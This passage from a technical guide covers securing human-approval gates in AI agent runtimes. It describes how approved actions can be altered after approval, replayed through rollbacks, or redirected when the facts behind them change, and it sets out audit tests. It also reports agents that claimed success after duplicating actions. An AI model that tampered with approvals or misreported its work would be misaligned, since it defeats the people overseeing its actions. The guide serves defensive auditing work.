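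**Level 2** covers any caller of the resume interface, which could be another employee's session, a compromised web front end or the agent itself. Edits from the approver and from an attacker may arrive through the same function, so the tool has to authenticate whoever supplies the answer. Some interfaces also let callers alter the saved run directly. LangChain, for example, documents how to choose an earlier checkpoint through its server, modify the state and resume from there.

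**Level 3** covers any person or program that can write to the backing store. A database administrator, a backup script or an agent with access to the session file can change the payment without calling the resume interface.

At levels 2 and 3, the product passes if it runs nothing and logs the refusal. A product may instead ignore the change and pay the original 1,200 euros to supplier 17. Zhu and colleagues call this outcome *neutralized* and count it as safe, because only the approved action ran. A reviewer should record it separately and check that the product logged the mismatch, because without that log entry an attempted theft looks like an ordinary payment.

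### Two ways to repair it

The tool can keep a protected copy of the approved descriptor and execute only that copy. ASU does this. If the agent submits arguments with the approval identifier and their digest doesn't match, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

Alternatively, the executor can accept an action from another source, recompute its digest immediately before execution and compare the result with the approved digest. This suits tools that have to rebuild the action anyway, such as those that receive it from the browser.

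Storing a copy of the action prevents changes only if every later step uses that copy, and a step that doesn't can be hard to spot in the code. Lobster, a workflow tool that Zhu and colleagues tested, checked a workflow and then read the workflow file again before running its command. Another program with access to the file could change it between those two reads, and the changed command ran in all five trials. When the researchers made Lobster use the checked copy throughout, the original command ran every time.

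A copy can also refer to things that change. If the descriptor is "run `pay.sh`", copying it doesn't prevent the script from being edited after approval. The descriptor should include a digest of the file, or the tool should save the file's contents with the approved action.

Recomputing the digest does not protect an action that can change after the comparison. Suppose the executor reads 1,200 euros from the database, confirms the digest, and then reads the database again to build the bank request. A second process can change the amount to 12,000 between the two reads. The check and the use must be *atomic*, meaning that no other process can change the data between them.

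Zhu and colleagues compared these repairs on four simplified models of approval flows. An atomic final check stopped every changed action in all four, while a non-atomic final check let a changed action through in all four. Protecting only the first data the program loaded worked in two models but failed in the other two, where a later step loaded something else.

They also tested repairs on five released packages. They changed the code in isolated copies of two, put a wrapper around two others, and turned on a documented security option in the fifth. The repairs stopped all 60 changed actions, 55 by refusing them and five by running the original action instead. But when they bound an approval in the package PromptSpeak only to the target, changed content got through in all five trials. They chose the packages deliberately and simulated the approvals, so these results show which mechanisms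 work but not how common the flaws are.

The simplest robust design combines both repairs. The executor loads the action once, computes the digest of that copy, compares it with a digest that the store's writers can't forge, and builds the bank request from the same copy. This design doesn't need a database lock on the arguments because the executor never reads them again.

Reviewers shouldn't rely on reading the code to find these faults. Zhu and colleagues built eight test cases, arranged in pairs. Both programs in a pair checked the same fields but had opposite outcomes, for example because one used the checked object and the other loaded a new one. Judging the programs only by whether they checked every field gave the right answer in four of the eight cases, no better than guessing.

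### Hooks and middleware that run later

Even an atomic check can come too early. Many frameworks let developers add hooks or *middleware*, code that can inspect or change what passes between components. If one hook asks for approval and the next converts currencies, fills in a default account or adds a recipient for company records, the approver will not have seen that change.

Kodathala and colleagues found that in CrewAI, a framework for running several agents together, a later hook could alter arguments that an earlier hook had approved. They rated the gap as low severity, presumably because an attacker would first have to get a hook into the program. But a non-malicious plugin can cause the same problem, so it is worth testing for even in a company that trusts its developers.

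The tool should finish all changes to the action before it builds the descriptor, and check the digest after the last hook. If a component has to alter the action later, the tool should ask for a new approval.

Auditors should also test retry middleware, because it can repeat an action without changing it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that, in experiments on failed tool calls, automatic retries in the client reduced the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An approval check placed above the retry code runs only once, even if the retry code sends the same payment request to a bank twice.

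### Making one approval work once

Checking a digest doesn't prevent an approved payment from being made twice, because the second payment has the same digest. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in the AI SDK, a library for building AI applications. Without an optional secret key, the library accepted all 15 actions that were changed after approval. With the key, it rejected all 15 but still accepted a repeat of a genuine signed approval in all five trials.

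Single use requires the executor to *consume* the approval, meaning to mark it as spent, before it pays. If the executor first checks that the approval is unused and marks it in a separate step, two simultaneous requests can both pass the check. A database can do both in one operation:

```text
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'consumed'
WHERE id = :approval_id
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND digest = :recomputed_digest
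  AND session = :current_session
  AND expires_at > :database_time
```

The executor continues only if its database update changed exactly one row. When two requests arrive together, one makes the change and the other changes no rows, because the status is no longer "approved". *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a similar gate, which uses up the permission in a ledger that handles competing requests as if they arrived one at a time. This step produces a temporary lease, and the executor cannot act without it.

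All instances of a service must share the record of consumed approvals. If each instance records only the approvals it has consumed itself, two instances could accept the same approval. Sharing the record matters more when an MCP client returns the server's saved state with a repeated call because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, any instance of the server can then resume the work.

The tool must check the expiry time both when the approver answers and when it consumes the approval. Otherwise, someone could approve the payment at 09:10, before the 09:15 deadline, and the agent could release it next month. LangGraph waits indefinitely, so the developer has to add a deadline. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, requires the service that makes decisions to refuse any approval after the deadline and allows a separate time limit for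 carrying out the action. It also requires a new policy check when the action resumes, so that an emergency stop still works after someone has approved the payment.

Rollbacks are harder to handle. Developers often return a run to an earlier checkpoint to recover from an error or try a different path. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that LangGraph then repeats only the steps after the checkpoint, including calls to outside services. If the run restarts before the approval step, LangGraph requests approval again. But if approval and payment are separate steps, the checkpoint between them already contains the approval, so restarting there would pay the supplier again without a new one.

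LangChain recommends putting side effects in separate steps where possible. This is good advice because it stops them from repeating when the approver answers, but it also creates a checkpoint between approval and execution. An attacker could use that checkpoint, and so could a developer who is only debugging a failed run.

The record of used approvals has to be stored outside the state that a rollback restores. If the record is a flag in the run, restoring the run to a point before the approval was used resets the flag to "approved, not yet used". Restoring the approval database from an old backup has the same effect, so the restore procedure should cancel all open approvals or compare them with the bank's records. ASU offers another safeguard, a short-lived signed token. The destination system checks the token, accepts it only once and keeps its own record of use.

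### What happened in ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues used these criteria to audit ten runtimes in October 2026. For nine of them, they wrote a test program, ran it in an isolated environment and replaced the language model with a stub that gave fixed responses. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they only read the released code. CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, so the results have twelve rows.

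A runtime passed the binding test if neither a caller of the resume interface nor someone with write access to the backing store could change the approved action. It got a partial result if only the latter could, and failed if someone could change the action without access to the store. To test single use, the researchers tried to reuse an approval by repeating the same call, by rolling back the run and trying again, and by applying the approval to a different call.

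They could measure binding in eight rows, of which three passed, one was partial and four failed:

| Runtime and version | Binding | Reason | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Ties the call's ID to one set of arguments and refuses a resumed run with different ones | Fails after a rollback |
| AutoGen code approval 0.7.5 | Pass | Runs exactly the code that the approver allowed | Pass |
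| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Refused five mismatched confirmations, but a writer of the session store can change the arguments | Fails after a rollback |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Runs the arguments in the saved thread when it resumes | Fails after a rollback |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Runs the arguments in the saved thread when it resumes | Fails after a rollback |
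| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Runs the arguments in the history that the caller supplies | Fails after a rollback |
| CrewAI tool-call hook 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity | A later hook can change approved arguments | Pass |

In the five runtimes that failed after a rollback, an approval could be used only once during a normal run, but could be used a second time if someone restored an earlier state. The researchers attribute this to approvals that lack their own nonce or expiry. CrewAI's hook and AutoGen's code approval passed because they require a new approval for every call and store none that could be reused.

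The OpenAI SDK shows why the two properties need separate tests. It had one of the strongest results for binding, but after a rollback it could make the correct payment twice. Because its approval code runs inside the agent's process, a compromised agent may also be able to approve its own request.

The MCP result is also narrow. The user's answer to the server's form isn't bound to any action, and the test passed because the arguments never left the server. A reviewer shouldn't assume the same result when the client resends the call with the server's saved state.

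Developers of the failing frameworks could reply that only a company's own trusted server should call the resume interface, which is a reasonable defense if it is true of the product under review. Kodathala and colleagues agree that a team can close several gaps by restricting who may resume a run and storing approvals with a nonce. They tested each framework's documented approval feature, not finished products, so a product built on LangGraph can pass and one built on the OpenAI SDK can fail.

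The results also depend on the version. *Loopjacking* (Arun Kumar, 2026) reported that attackers could swap approved arguments in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they measured, and the swap worked on all three, including the two outside the published range. When the same call was simply repeated, it ran twice on the two 3.0 releases but only once on 3.1.3. Reviewers should therefore rerun the tests on the exact version the customer uses, and again after each upgrade, even if an advisory doesn't list that version.

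The audit excluded the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The researchers wrote manual test procedures for these agents but didn't run them, so the audit provides no evidence for or against the agents. Its counts also omit every result that depended on reading code or documentation, including all OpenClaw results. The smolagents library had no built-in approval feature to test.

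### When the executor crashes

If the executor marks the approval as used, sends the payment and loses power before the bank replies, it restarts with a used approval and no result. Its records don't show whether the bank paid supplier 17 or the request never left the machine.

A crash between making a payment and consuming its approval causes a problem in either order. If the executor pays first, the crash leaves a valid approval for a payment that has already happened, and the agent can use it again. Consuming the approval first is safer for payments because the worst result is an unpaid invoice, but someone still has to find out what happened.

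According to Saha's draft, an approval protocol can ensure that each approval authorizes at most one attempt, and that each request has one recorded decision and one recorded outcome. Because payment happens outside the protocol, it can't by itself ensure that the bank pays only once. The draft therefore requires a durable record of the intended action before the executor receives permission to act. After a crash, the operator can investigate any intended action that has no recorded result.

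Saha's draft forbids the executor from resending the payment unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Otherwise, the executor must report the outcome as a timeout and leave the bank or an operator to resolve it.

Li proved that checking the bank's ledger before retrying isn't always enough to prevent a duplicate payment. If the executor gets no reply and the ledger doesn't show the payment, the network may have lost the request, or the request may be delayed and the bank will process it later. The executor can't tell which has happened. Any method that always completes a lost payment must eventually send it again, which creates a duplicate if the original request was delayed for long enough.

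Waiting before a retry works if the delay has a known limit, but few services publish one. If the bank guarantees that it will process or drop a request within ten minutes, and its ledger is at most two minutes behind, the executor can check the ledger after twelve minutes and safely retry if the request isn't there.

An *idempotency key*, an identifier that the executor sends with the payment, avoids the problem. The bank executes at most one request with a given key and returns the original result if the same request arrives again. The executor can therefore repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer, even if the first request is still on its way. Saha's rule against resending is stricter than necessary for a bank that handles keys this way.

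Saha recommends deriving the key from the permit that allows the action. For the supplier payment, the key could be a digest of the approval's ID. The key then survives a restart, and a rollback that reuses the approval also reuses the key, so the bank can stop the second payment even if the agent tool doesn't. Some services also check binding by refusing a repeated key with different parameters. Li's simulated billing service does this, following the payment company Stripe, so a retry for 12,000 euros would fail.

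Li measured how much keys help in 25,930 test runs with nine language models and six simulated services. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when a check could immediately show whether it had happened. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. The sender could not have prevented that second delivery.

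Offering a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% in Li's comparison. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The executor, not the model, should therefore create the key. When Li added code that attached keys automatically, every required action happened exactly once in 99% of tasks.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent still reported completing the task. The services were simulated and Li injected the faults, so these figures don't show how often real payments run twice.

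If a bank doesn't accept keys, the company has to risk either duplicate or missed payments. For payments, it is usually better to stop and have a person check the bank's records. The tool should also keep counting the uncertain amount in its spending total. Saha's draft releases the money reserved for an action if no report arrives within the time limit, but after a crash the bank may already have paid. The total would then be 1,200 euros too low until someone corrected it.

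### Tests

Auditors should use a fresh approval for each attempt. Before each test, they should confirm that an unchanged payment goes through, because an executor that fails on every payment would otherwise appear to pass.

1. **Approver's edit.** Lower the amount to 1,000 euros while approving. Then approve another payment and try to edit it after answering. The product passes if the first payment runs as edited and its record contains both versions, while the second edit doesn't run without a new approval.

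2. **Resume interface.** Approve 1,200 euros to supplier 17, change one argument and resume through every documented interface. If the caller supplies the history, change it there and keep the call's ID. The product passes if nothing runs and it logs each refusal. Record a payment with the original arguments as neutralized, and treat a missing log entry as a finding.

3. **Backing store.** Repeat the test by editing the checkpoint, session file or database row. Then pause the executor between its digest check and the bank request, and edit the action there. The product passes if nothing runs and it logs the refusal in both cases. If the executor already holds a separate copy in the second case, payment of the original amount is also safe.

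4. **Later hooks.** Add a harmless test hook after the approval hook and have it change the payment reference. The product passes if it refuses the changed payment or asks for approval again.

5. **Mixed answers.** Leave two payments pending in one run, approve only the second and reverse their order before resuming. The product passes if only the approved payment runs.

6. **Repeated use.** Use one approval twice in a row, then use another in two simultaneous requests sent to different server instances. Try a third from another session and a fourth after its deadline. Repeat the simultaneous test several hundred times, with a delay before consumption, because this fault may appear only occasionally. The product passes if the first two approvals produce one payment each, the last two produce none, and it logs every refusal.

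7. **Rollback.** Complete a payment, return the run to each saved checkpoint and resume it. Then restore the approval database from a backup made before the payment. The product passes if the ledger never shows a second payment without a new approval.

8. **Crash and lost reply.** Stop the executor just after it consumes the approval, just after it sends the payment, and just before it records the result. Also have the mock bank delay a request until after the first retry. The product passes if the bank never pays twice, every retry has the same idempotency key, and the tool reports any outcome it can't establish as unknown.

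## Changes in the surrounding facts after approval

A payment can go wrong even if nobody alters the approved action or reuses the approval, because the action depends on facts stored elsewhere. Suppose a product's descriptor names supplier 17 and the amount but leaves out the bank account, which the executor looks up when it pays. An employee approves the payment at 09:05, and somebody changes the supplier's account in the database at 09:10:

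```text
09:05  approved   pay 1200 EUR to supplier 17   (account on file ends 4417)
09:10  changed    account on file for supplier 17 now ends 9920
09:12  executed   pay 1200 EUR to supplier 17   (money goes to 9920)
```

The digest at 09:12 matches the approved one because the supplier, amount and currency are the same. The approver saw nothing about the new account, which may belong to a thief or may be the supplier's own account at a new bank.

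Engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes how this can happen between an agent's tool calls, for example when an agent reads a file and later acts on what it read. The gap can be much shorter, as in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen a button but before it clicks, so that the same click does something else. An approval gate lengthens the gap, sometimes by days. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists "checked once, trusted forever" among the root causes of security flaws in coding agents.

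### Two repairs for the changed account

If the host puts the account ending 4417 in the descriptor and the executor sends that account number to the bank, the money can't go to 9920 under this approval. If the executor instead sends "supplier 17" to a payment service that looks up the account again, the money can still go to 9920. With the account fixed in the descriptor, a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks goes to the old account.

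The host can also store the version number of the supplier's record, which rises with every edit. When the descriptor contains version 41, the executor pays only if the record is still at that version. This *version precondition* catches any edit to the record, including kinds the designers didn't anticipate, but it also stops the payment when somebody corrects the supplier's phone number.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose tool overwrote newer work because it did not check the file's version. One session asked to overwrite a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the tool confirmed the requester, path, operation and permissions, but not the version, and overwrote the second session's work. This was the only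 live run that released an outdated approval. The researchers then constructed 300 cases. Without a version check, the tool overwrote newer work in all 160 cases that contained it. With the check, the tool blocked those 160 writes and allowed the other 140, where the file was unchanged or somebody had approved the write again.

It makes sense to use both repairs for a payment. The account in the descriptor fixes where the money can go, and a check on the supplier's record determines whether to send it.

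### Which changes should stop the action

If a cautious designer put every available fact into the digest, almost every approval would be out of date by the time it was used, and operators would be tempted to turn the check off.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or making a data snapshot live. The researchers paired changes that made an action unsafe with changes that didn't. For instance, a failed validation and an updated audit number both raise a snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to publish. They made each change at the worst possible moment in a PostgreSQL database and ran 3,520 scripted trials for each kind of check.

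| Check at the moment of writing | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The last row looks perfect because the researchers wrote the conditions for these operations. When they added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, the condition check missed all five. The two checks for change caught the three dangers that altered the record itself, but all the checks missed the two that changed data elsewhere, such as a quota that had run out.

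A version check blocks too much, and a condition check misses anything left off its list. A useful compromise is to list the fields that can change without consequence and treat every other change as relevant. If someone adds a new field to the supplier record, the payment then stops until someone decides whether the field matters. A list of fields to watch would ignore the new field by default.

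To decide what belongs on the list, a reviewer can go through the facts behind an action and ask whether a different value would have changed the approver's answer. For the invoice, the result might look like this:

| Fact | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Supplier 17's bank account | Put it in the descriptor, and ask again if the account on file differs |
| Whether the invoice is unpaid | Require it at execution |
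| Whether the company has blocked the supplier | Check at execution, and refuse if so |
| The approver's right to approve | Check again at execution |
| Money left in the budget | Reserve 1,200 euros while the request waits |
| An exchange rate, if there is one | Approve a range or a maximum cost |
| The supplier's phone number | Ignore |

### Checking and acting in one step

Even the right check can fail if it runs too early. The executor could find supplier 17 at version 41 and begin the payment just as somebody saves version 42. The check and the action therefore have to be a single atomic operation, as with the digest comparison in the previous section.

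The simplest atomic method is *compare-and-swap*, which writes a new value only if the current value is the expected one. Many services already offer it. Zheng and colleagues note that web services have the `If-Match` header, and that the database DynamoDB and the server-management system Kubernetes have equivalents.

The expected version must come from the tool's own record of what it read. Zheng and colleagues compared this with using the version that the language model wrote into its proposal. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the check used the model's version, and in none when it used the tool's record. The worst model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. If a record moves from version 17 to 18 and the model has written 18 by mistake, the check passes even though the record has changed. The wrong versions in this study were mistakes by small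 models, but a hostile agent could write a higher number on purpose.

Infrastructure tools have a similar weakness. HashiCorp's *HTTP 412 Status Encountered When Uploading a New State File Version* describes a service that refuses an upload unless its serial number is higher than the current one. The service reads that number from the request rather than the uploaded file, so the check prevents accidental overwriting but wouldn't stop a caller who states a higher number.

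*Transactions* protect decisions that depend on several records. A database transaction groups reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In the strictest mode, called *serializable*, the database also makes the result the same as if the transactions had run one after another. The executor can instead *lock* the records it needs, which makes other writers wait. Both methods prevented every unsafe write in the same trials. Serializable transactions took a median of 0.68 milliseconds and locking took 0.52, compared with 0.10 for a version check. These delays are no reason to omit either method when the action has just waited minutes for a person's approval.

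Locks work only if every process that writes the data uses them. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, one process deleted a file's record while another added a reference to it. A delete command with the condition "only if there are no references" caught existing references but missed all 100 that the other process was adding at that moment, because the command read a slightly older snapshot of the database. The problem disappeared when both processes had to lock the file's record first. If a company keeps bank accounts in a different table from suppliers, the screen for editing accounts and the payment executor also need to lock the same record first.

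A bank can't join the customer's database transaction. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, suggest a sequence for outside services like this, but they leave building and testing it to future work. Applied to the invoice, it might look like this:

```text
1. Lock supplier 17 and the invoice.
2. Stop unless the account matches and the invoice is unpaid.
3. Consume the approval, reserve the money, mark the invoice "being paid"
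   and store the intended payment.
4. Commit these changes and release the locks.
5. Send the payment to the approved account, with an idempotency key.
6. Record the bank's answer, or mark the outcome as unknown.
```

Somebody could still change the account between steps 4 and 5, but the money would go to the approved account because the bank request names it. The mark on the invoice also stops a colleague from paying it by hand, if the colleague's software checks for the mark.

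### Facts that change while a person decides

A tool waiting over a weekend for an approver's answer has to release its database lock, and other people and agents can then use the same budget or inventory.

As with the simultaneous 450-euro payments described earlier, two requests can together exceed a shared budget even though each is within it. Peng and Wu point out that a database that only checks for two writes to the same account will not detect this conflict if the money comes from different accounts. When they sent 256 requests against a budget with room for 50, a tool that checked first and acted later let through about 79.

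Rechecking the budget at execution prevents overspending, but an approved payment may then fail because another request has used the money. A system can instead *hold* the budget, so that competing requests wait, or *reserve* the amount, so that competing requests immediately see less money available. In tests with a one-second approval delay and competitors for the same budget, every approved payment that relied on rechecking failed because a competitor had taken the money. Holds and reservations preserved every approval but slowed the prototype down. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the delay with reservations and 7.5% with holds, compared with 18% with rechecking.

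Reservations suit money, seats and other countable resources. They also need limits, because a hostile agent could tie up a whole budget just by requesting payments. A refused or expired request should release its reservation, and the tool should check the limit on open requests before it reserves anything.

A short expiry gives limited protection. In the running example, the 15-minute approval was only five minutes old when the account changed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a short time limit penalises careful reviewers, while a long one leaves time for quick edits. Facts can also go out of date without anyone editing them. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies how long a language model's approval remains valid in systems that keep changing on their own. Expiry is a sensible backstop for changes that no check covers, but it does not replace checks for known ones.

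A *snapshot*, a saved copy of the facts behind a request, lets the tool detect what has changed and show the difference in a fresh review, but it doesn't stop those facts from changing. A new card showing "account changed from 4417 to 9920 at 09:10" is much more useful than the original card with a new number.

The agent also needs a clear explanation when a check blocks its action. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded to a block when no retry would have been safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. The check blocks unsafe retries either way, but each retry could send another request to a tired approver.

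### How code review and infrastructure tools handle it

Software teams have dealt with outdated approvals for years. On the code platform GitHub, a developer proposes changes in a *pull request*, and a reviewer approves the difference between the proposed code and the existing code. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records this difference at the time of approval. If the difference later changes, for example because the developer adds code or somebody merges a related pull request, GitHub can dismiss the approval as stale and require a new one.

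GitHub tightened its approval rules in 2023 (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*). Approvals now also lapse if there is a change in the *merge base*, the last version that the proposed and existing code have in common. An approval counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

Work elsewhere in the project doesn't necessarily make an approval stale, even though two changes that are fine separately may not work together. To catch such conflicts, a team on GitHub can require the proposed code to be up to date with the main version before merging, or use a *merge queue*, which runs the automated tests on the combined result. This division of work is worth copying in agent tools, with the reviewer approving a limited set of changes and automated tests checking the surrounding code again just before the merge.

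An auditor can't assume these protections are on, because dismissing stale approvals is optional and administrators are exempt from the restrictions by default. Teams can instead require someone other than the author to approve the latest change, which leaves earlier approvals in place. GitHub describes dismissal as safer against unapproved code being added to an approved pull request.

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating and changing servers from configuration files, uses much broader checks. It first produces a *plan* that lists every proposed change. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that a saved plan contains the configuration, the software versions and the recorded state of the infrastructure, and that applying it makes only the listed changes. According to an answer in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan also includes the serial number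 of that state, and Terraform will not apply the plan if the latest state has a different number.

Applying one Terraform plan invalidates every other plan made from the same state. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends allowing only one unapplied plan at a time. If several plans are pending, each approval must identify the plan it covers so that a later one doesn't run in its place.

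Terraform's check can stop a plan unnecessarily. A reply in another forum thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, explains that any operation that changes the recorded state makes a plan stale, even if the change doesn't matter in practice.

A check that compares recorded versions can also miss real changes. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Apply Terraform configuration*, the user saves a plan to put a file into a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket outside Terraform. The recorded state hasn't changed, so Terraform starts to apply the plan and fails only when the cloud provider reports that the bucket is missing. Terraform doesn't automatically undo changes it made before the failure. Similarly, an agent tool that compares versions in its own supplier database would miss a supplier closing its bank account.

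### ADR-132: a check that ran too early

TYPO3's ADR-132, a design record from August 2026, shows how a correct digest check can fail because of its timing. It concerns nr-llm, an extension that runs agents in the TYPO3 content management system. An agent may request several tool calls at once, and one answer covers the whole group, called a *turn*. Before a request can continue a paused run, it must *claim* the run. This atomic step prevents two requests from continuing the run at the same time.

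On the main approval screen, the old code compared the digest before it claimed the run. The Tool Playground, as an earlier section described, carried no digest at all and could approve a turn that it had never displayed. The early comparison could go wrong if two reviewers answered together:

```text
Request from B   reads the run: turn 1, digest matches
Request from A   claims the run; the tool pays supplier 17
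Agent            asks to pay supplier 18; the run waits again with turn 2
Request from B   claims the run and releases turn 2
```

Reviewer B approved a payment to supplier 17, but the tool paid supplier 18. The claim worked as designed, since only one request held the run at any time. But the developers had overlooked that by the time B's request claimed the run, it could be waiting again with a different turn.

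In the repaired version, every approval contains the digest of the turn that the reviewer saw. The shared code claims the run, reloads its state, and compares the digest with this fresh copy. If they match, it executes that same copy. If the digest is missing or different, nothing executes, and the run goes back to waiting for somebody to review the current turn.

The code still reads the state once before the claim, but only to check whether it is readable. If the state is damaged, the run stays in the queue with the evidence intact. Without this early read, the first click on "approve" would claim the run and then have to end it, which would delete the damaged state.

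The record also fixes a second defect. Previously, if the software couldn't save an approval, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so a destructive call could run without any record of who had approved it. Now a turn that could write anything runs only if the software has saved the approval, and the software treats unknown tools as ones that write. Read-only turns can still continue without a saved approval. A refusal must name the right turn, but it takes effect even if the software can't save it, because otherwise a faulty log would keep a dangerous request open for someone else to approve.

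The digest covers only the pending calls. Leaving out the conversation and its counters is reasonable, because they change every round and would make every digest stale. However, if the agent requests an identical payment in turn 2, an answer meant for turn 1 might match it, unless each call has its own identifier. The digest also does not cover the supplier's account or the invoice's status. ADR-132 makes sure that the reviewer's answer reaches the right calls, but the tool still needs separate checks on the facts behind them.

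### Can software find these gaps automatically?

TOCTOU-Bench tries to measure how often facts could change between an agent reading them and acting on them. Lilienthal and Hong took the 97 tasks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo and removed those about injected instructions and those with only one tool call. They examined the remaining 66 by hand and found 56 in which one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it not having changed. The benchmark counts these opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

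Their detector gave the language model GPT-4o the descriptions of all the tools and asked which pairs of calls could create a gap. A monitor then watched for those pairs and was designed to stop the agent and warn the user. The detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent produced. Its AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, was 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans. The 25% is the share of vulnerable sequences that the detector caught, although the paper calls it "detection accuracy".

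The researchers also tried two ways to reduce the risk. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining risky pairs of calls into one tool removed the model's reasoning step between them and cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. The shorter gap leaves less time for an accidental change, but an attacker who can time a change may still hit it, and only an atomic operation closes it. All the methods together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. This improvement is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain why the share started at 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable.

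The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to missing context, because the detector saw only the tool descriptions and not the user's request or the plan. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably do better, but it would still lack that information. A warning from such a detector is worth investigating, but a clean result means very little if the detector misses about six in seven problems. The executor should therefore check the facts behind every consequential action, flagged or not.

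### File links that change target

Suppose an agent asks to overwrite `reports/march.csv`, a symbolic link to a harmless draft. If another process points the link at the payroll file after approval, the approved text is still accurate, but the tool overwrites the payroll file. Changing a link between check and use is a classic attack on ordinary programs, as Lilienthal and Hong note, and agent tools are also vulnerable to it.

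Both the descriptor and the card should include the final path. At execution, the tool should open the file once without following links, confirm that it is the approved file, and write to it without reopening it. If the tool checks the path and then opens the file again by name, somebody can change the link in between. The folders in the path need the same protection, because any of them can also be a link.

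### Effects that the descriptor doesn't name

Some approved actions have effects that the approval's recorded fields don't describe. For example, `make clean` deletes different files in different projects. Yang Wang found that checking the recorded fields can't reveal such effects. Stronger signatures and stricter comparisons of the same fields don't help, but three other defences do.

*Isolation* means running the command where it can reach only what the approved action needs, such as one folder, with no stored credentials and no network access. The command then can't cause hidden effects outside that area, so the tool doesn't have to predict them, though hidden effects inside the area are still possible.

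A *clean environment* has no leftover files or settings that could change what a command does. The tool builds it from a known source with fixed software versions and discards it afterwards. Similarly, when one machine plans a change and another applies it, HashiCorp recommends saving the whole working folder after planning, restoring it at the same path, and using the same operating system and identical plugins. This reproduces the environment that existed at review, including anything harmful already in it, so the environment has to be clean before the review as well.

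The most informative defence is to show the approver the *resolved effects*, the actual changes a command would make, and ask for approval of those instead of the command. Terraform's plans show these changes for servers. For files, a trial run in a copy of the workspace gives the approver the same information, as in Caper. The tool should then transfer exactly the approved changes to the real files instead of running the command again, because the result might differ.

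Even resolved effects can be incomplete. Terraform plans mark some values as "known after apply" because the cloud provider chooses them later. An approval card should mark such gaps just as clearly, and the tool should ask for approval again if a missing value turns out to matter, such as the address of a server that will receive customer data.

### Tests

Changing the facts at random moments rarely exposes these faults. In the trials by Zheng and colleagues, a tool that checked the facts and then wrote in a separate step missed every harmful change made between the two steps. When the changes came at random moments, it made an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts. Auditors should therefore pause the executor between the check and the write in a test environment, and change the facts during the pause.

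1. **Changed account.** Approve the payment to supplier 17, change the account on file and let the payment continue. Repeat this with the executor paused between its last check and the bank request. The product passes if the new account receives nothing. In the first run it should also stop and show an approver the old and new accounts.

2. **Relevant and irrelevant facts.** Change each fact in the company's list after approval, one at a time. Pay the invoice by hand, block the supplier, withdraw the approver's rights and correct the phone number. The product passes if every relevant change stops the payment and the phone number doesn't. Then add a field that nobody has classified. A payment that continues without review is a finding.

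3. **Version number.** Have the agent supply a version higher than the current one, and then edit the record until it reaches that number. The product passes if the executor ignores the agent's number and refuses the payment.

4. **Shared budget.** Leave 1,500 euros in the budget and approve two payments of 1,200 euros at the same moment, from two sessions. The product passes if the ledger shows only one. Then submit a payment, refuse it and let another expire. The product passes if both amounts return to the budget.

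5. **Two simultaneous reviewers.** Open the same pending payment to supplier 17 as reviewers A and B. Submit B's approval and pause it just before it claims the run. Let A's approval go through, have the agent request a payment to supplier 18, and then release B's approval. Repeat this on every approval screen and interface, with B refusing the payment, and with a second request identical to the first. The product passes if B's answer has no effect on the new request and the tool asks for a fresh review.

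6. **Unsaved approval.** Make the approval log unavailable and approve a payment, then refuse another. The product passes if neither payment runs and the refused one can't be approved later.

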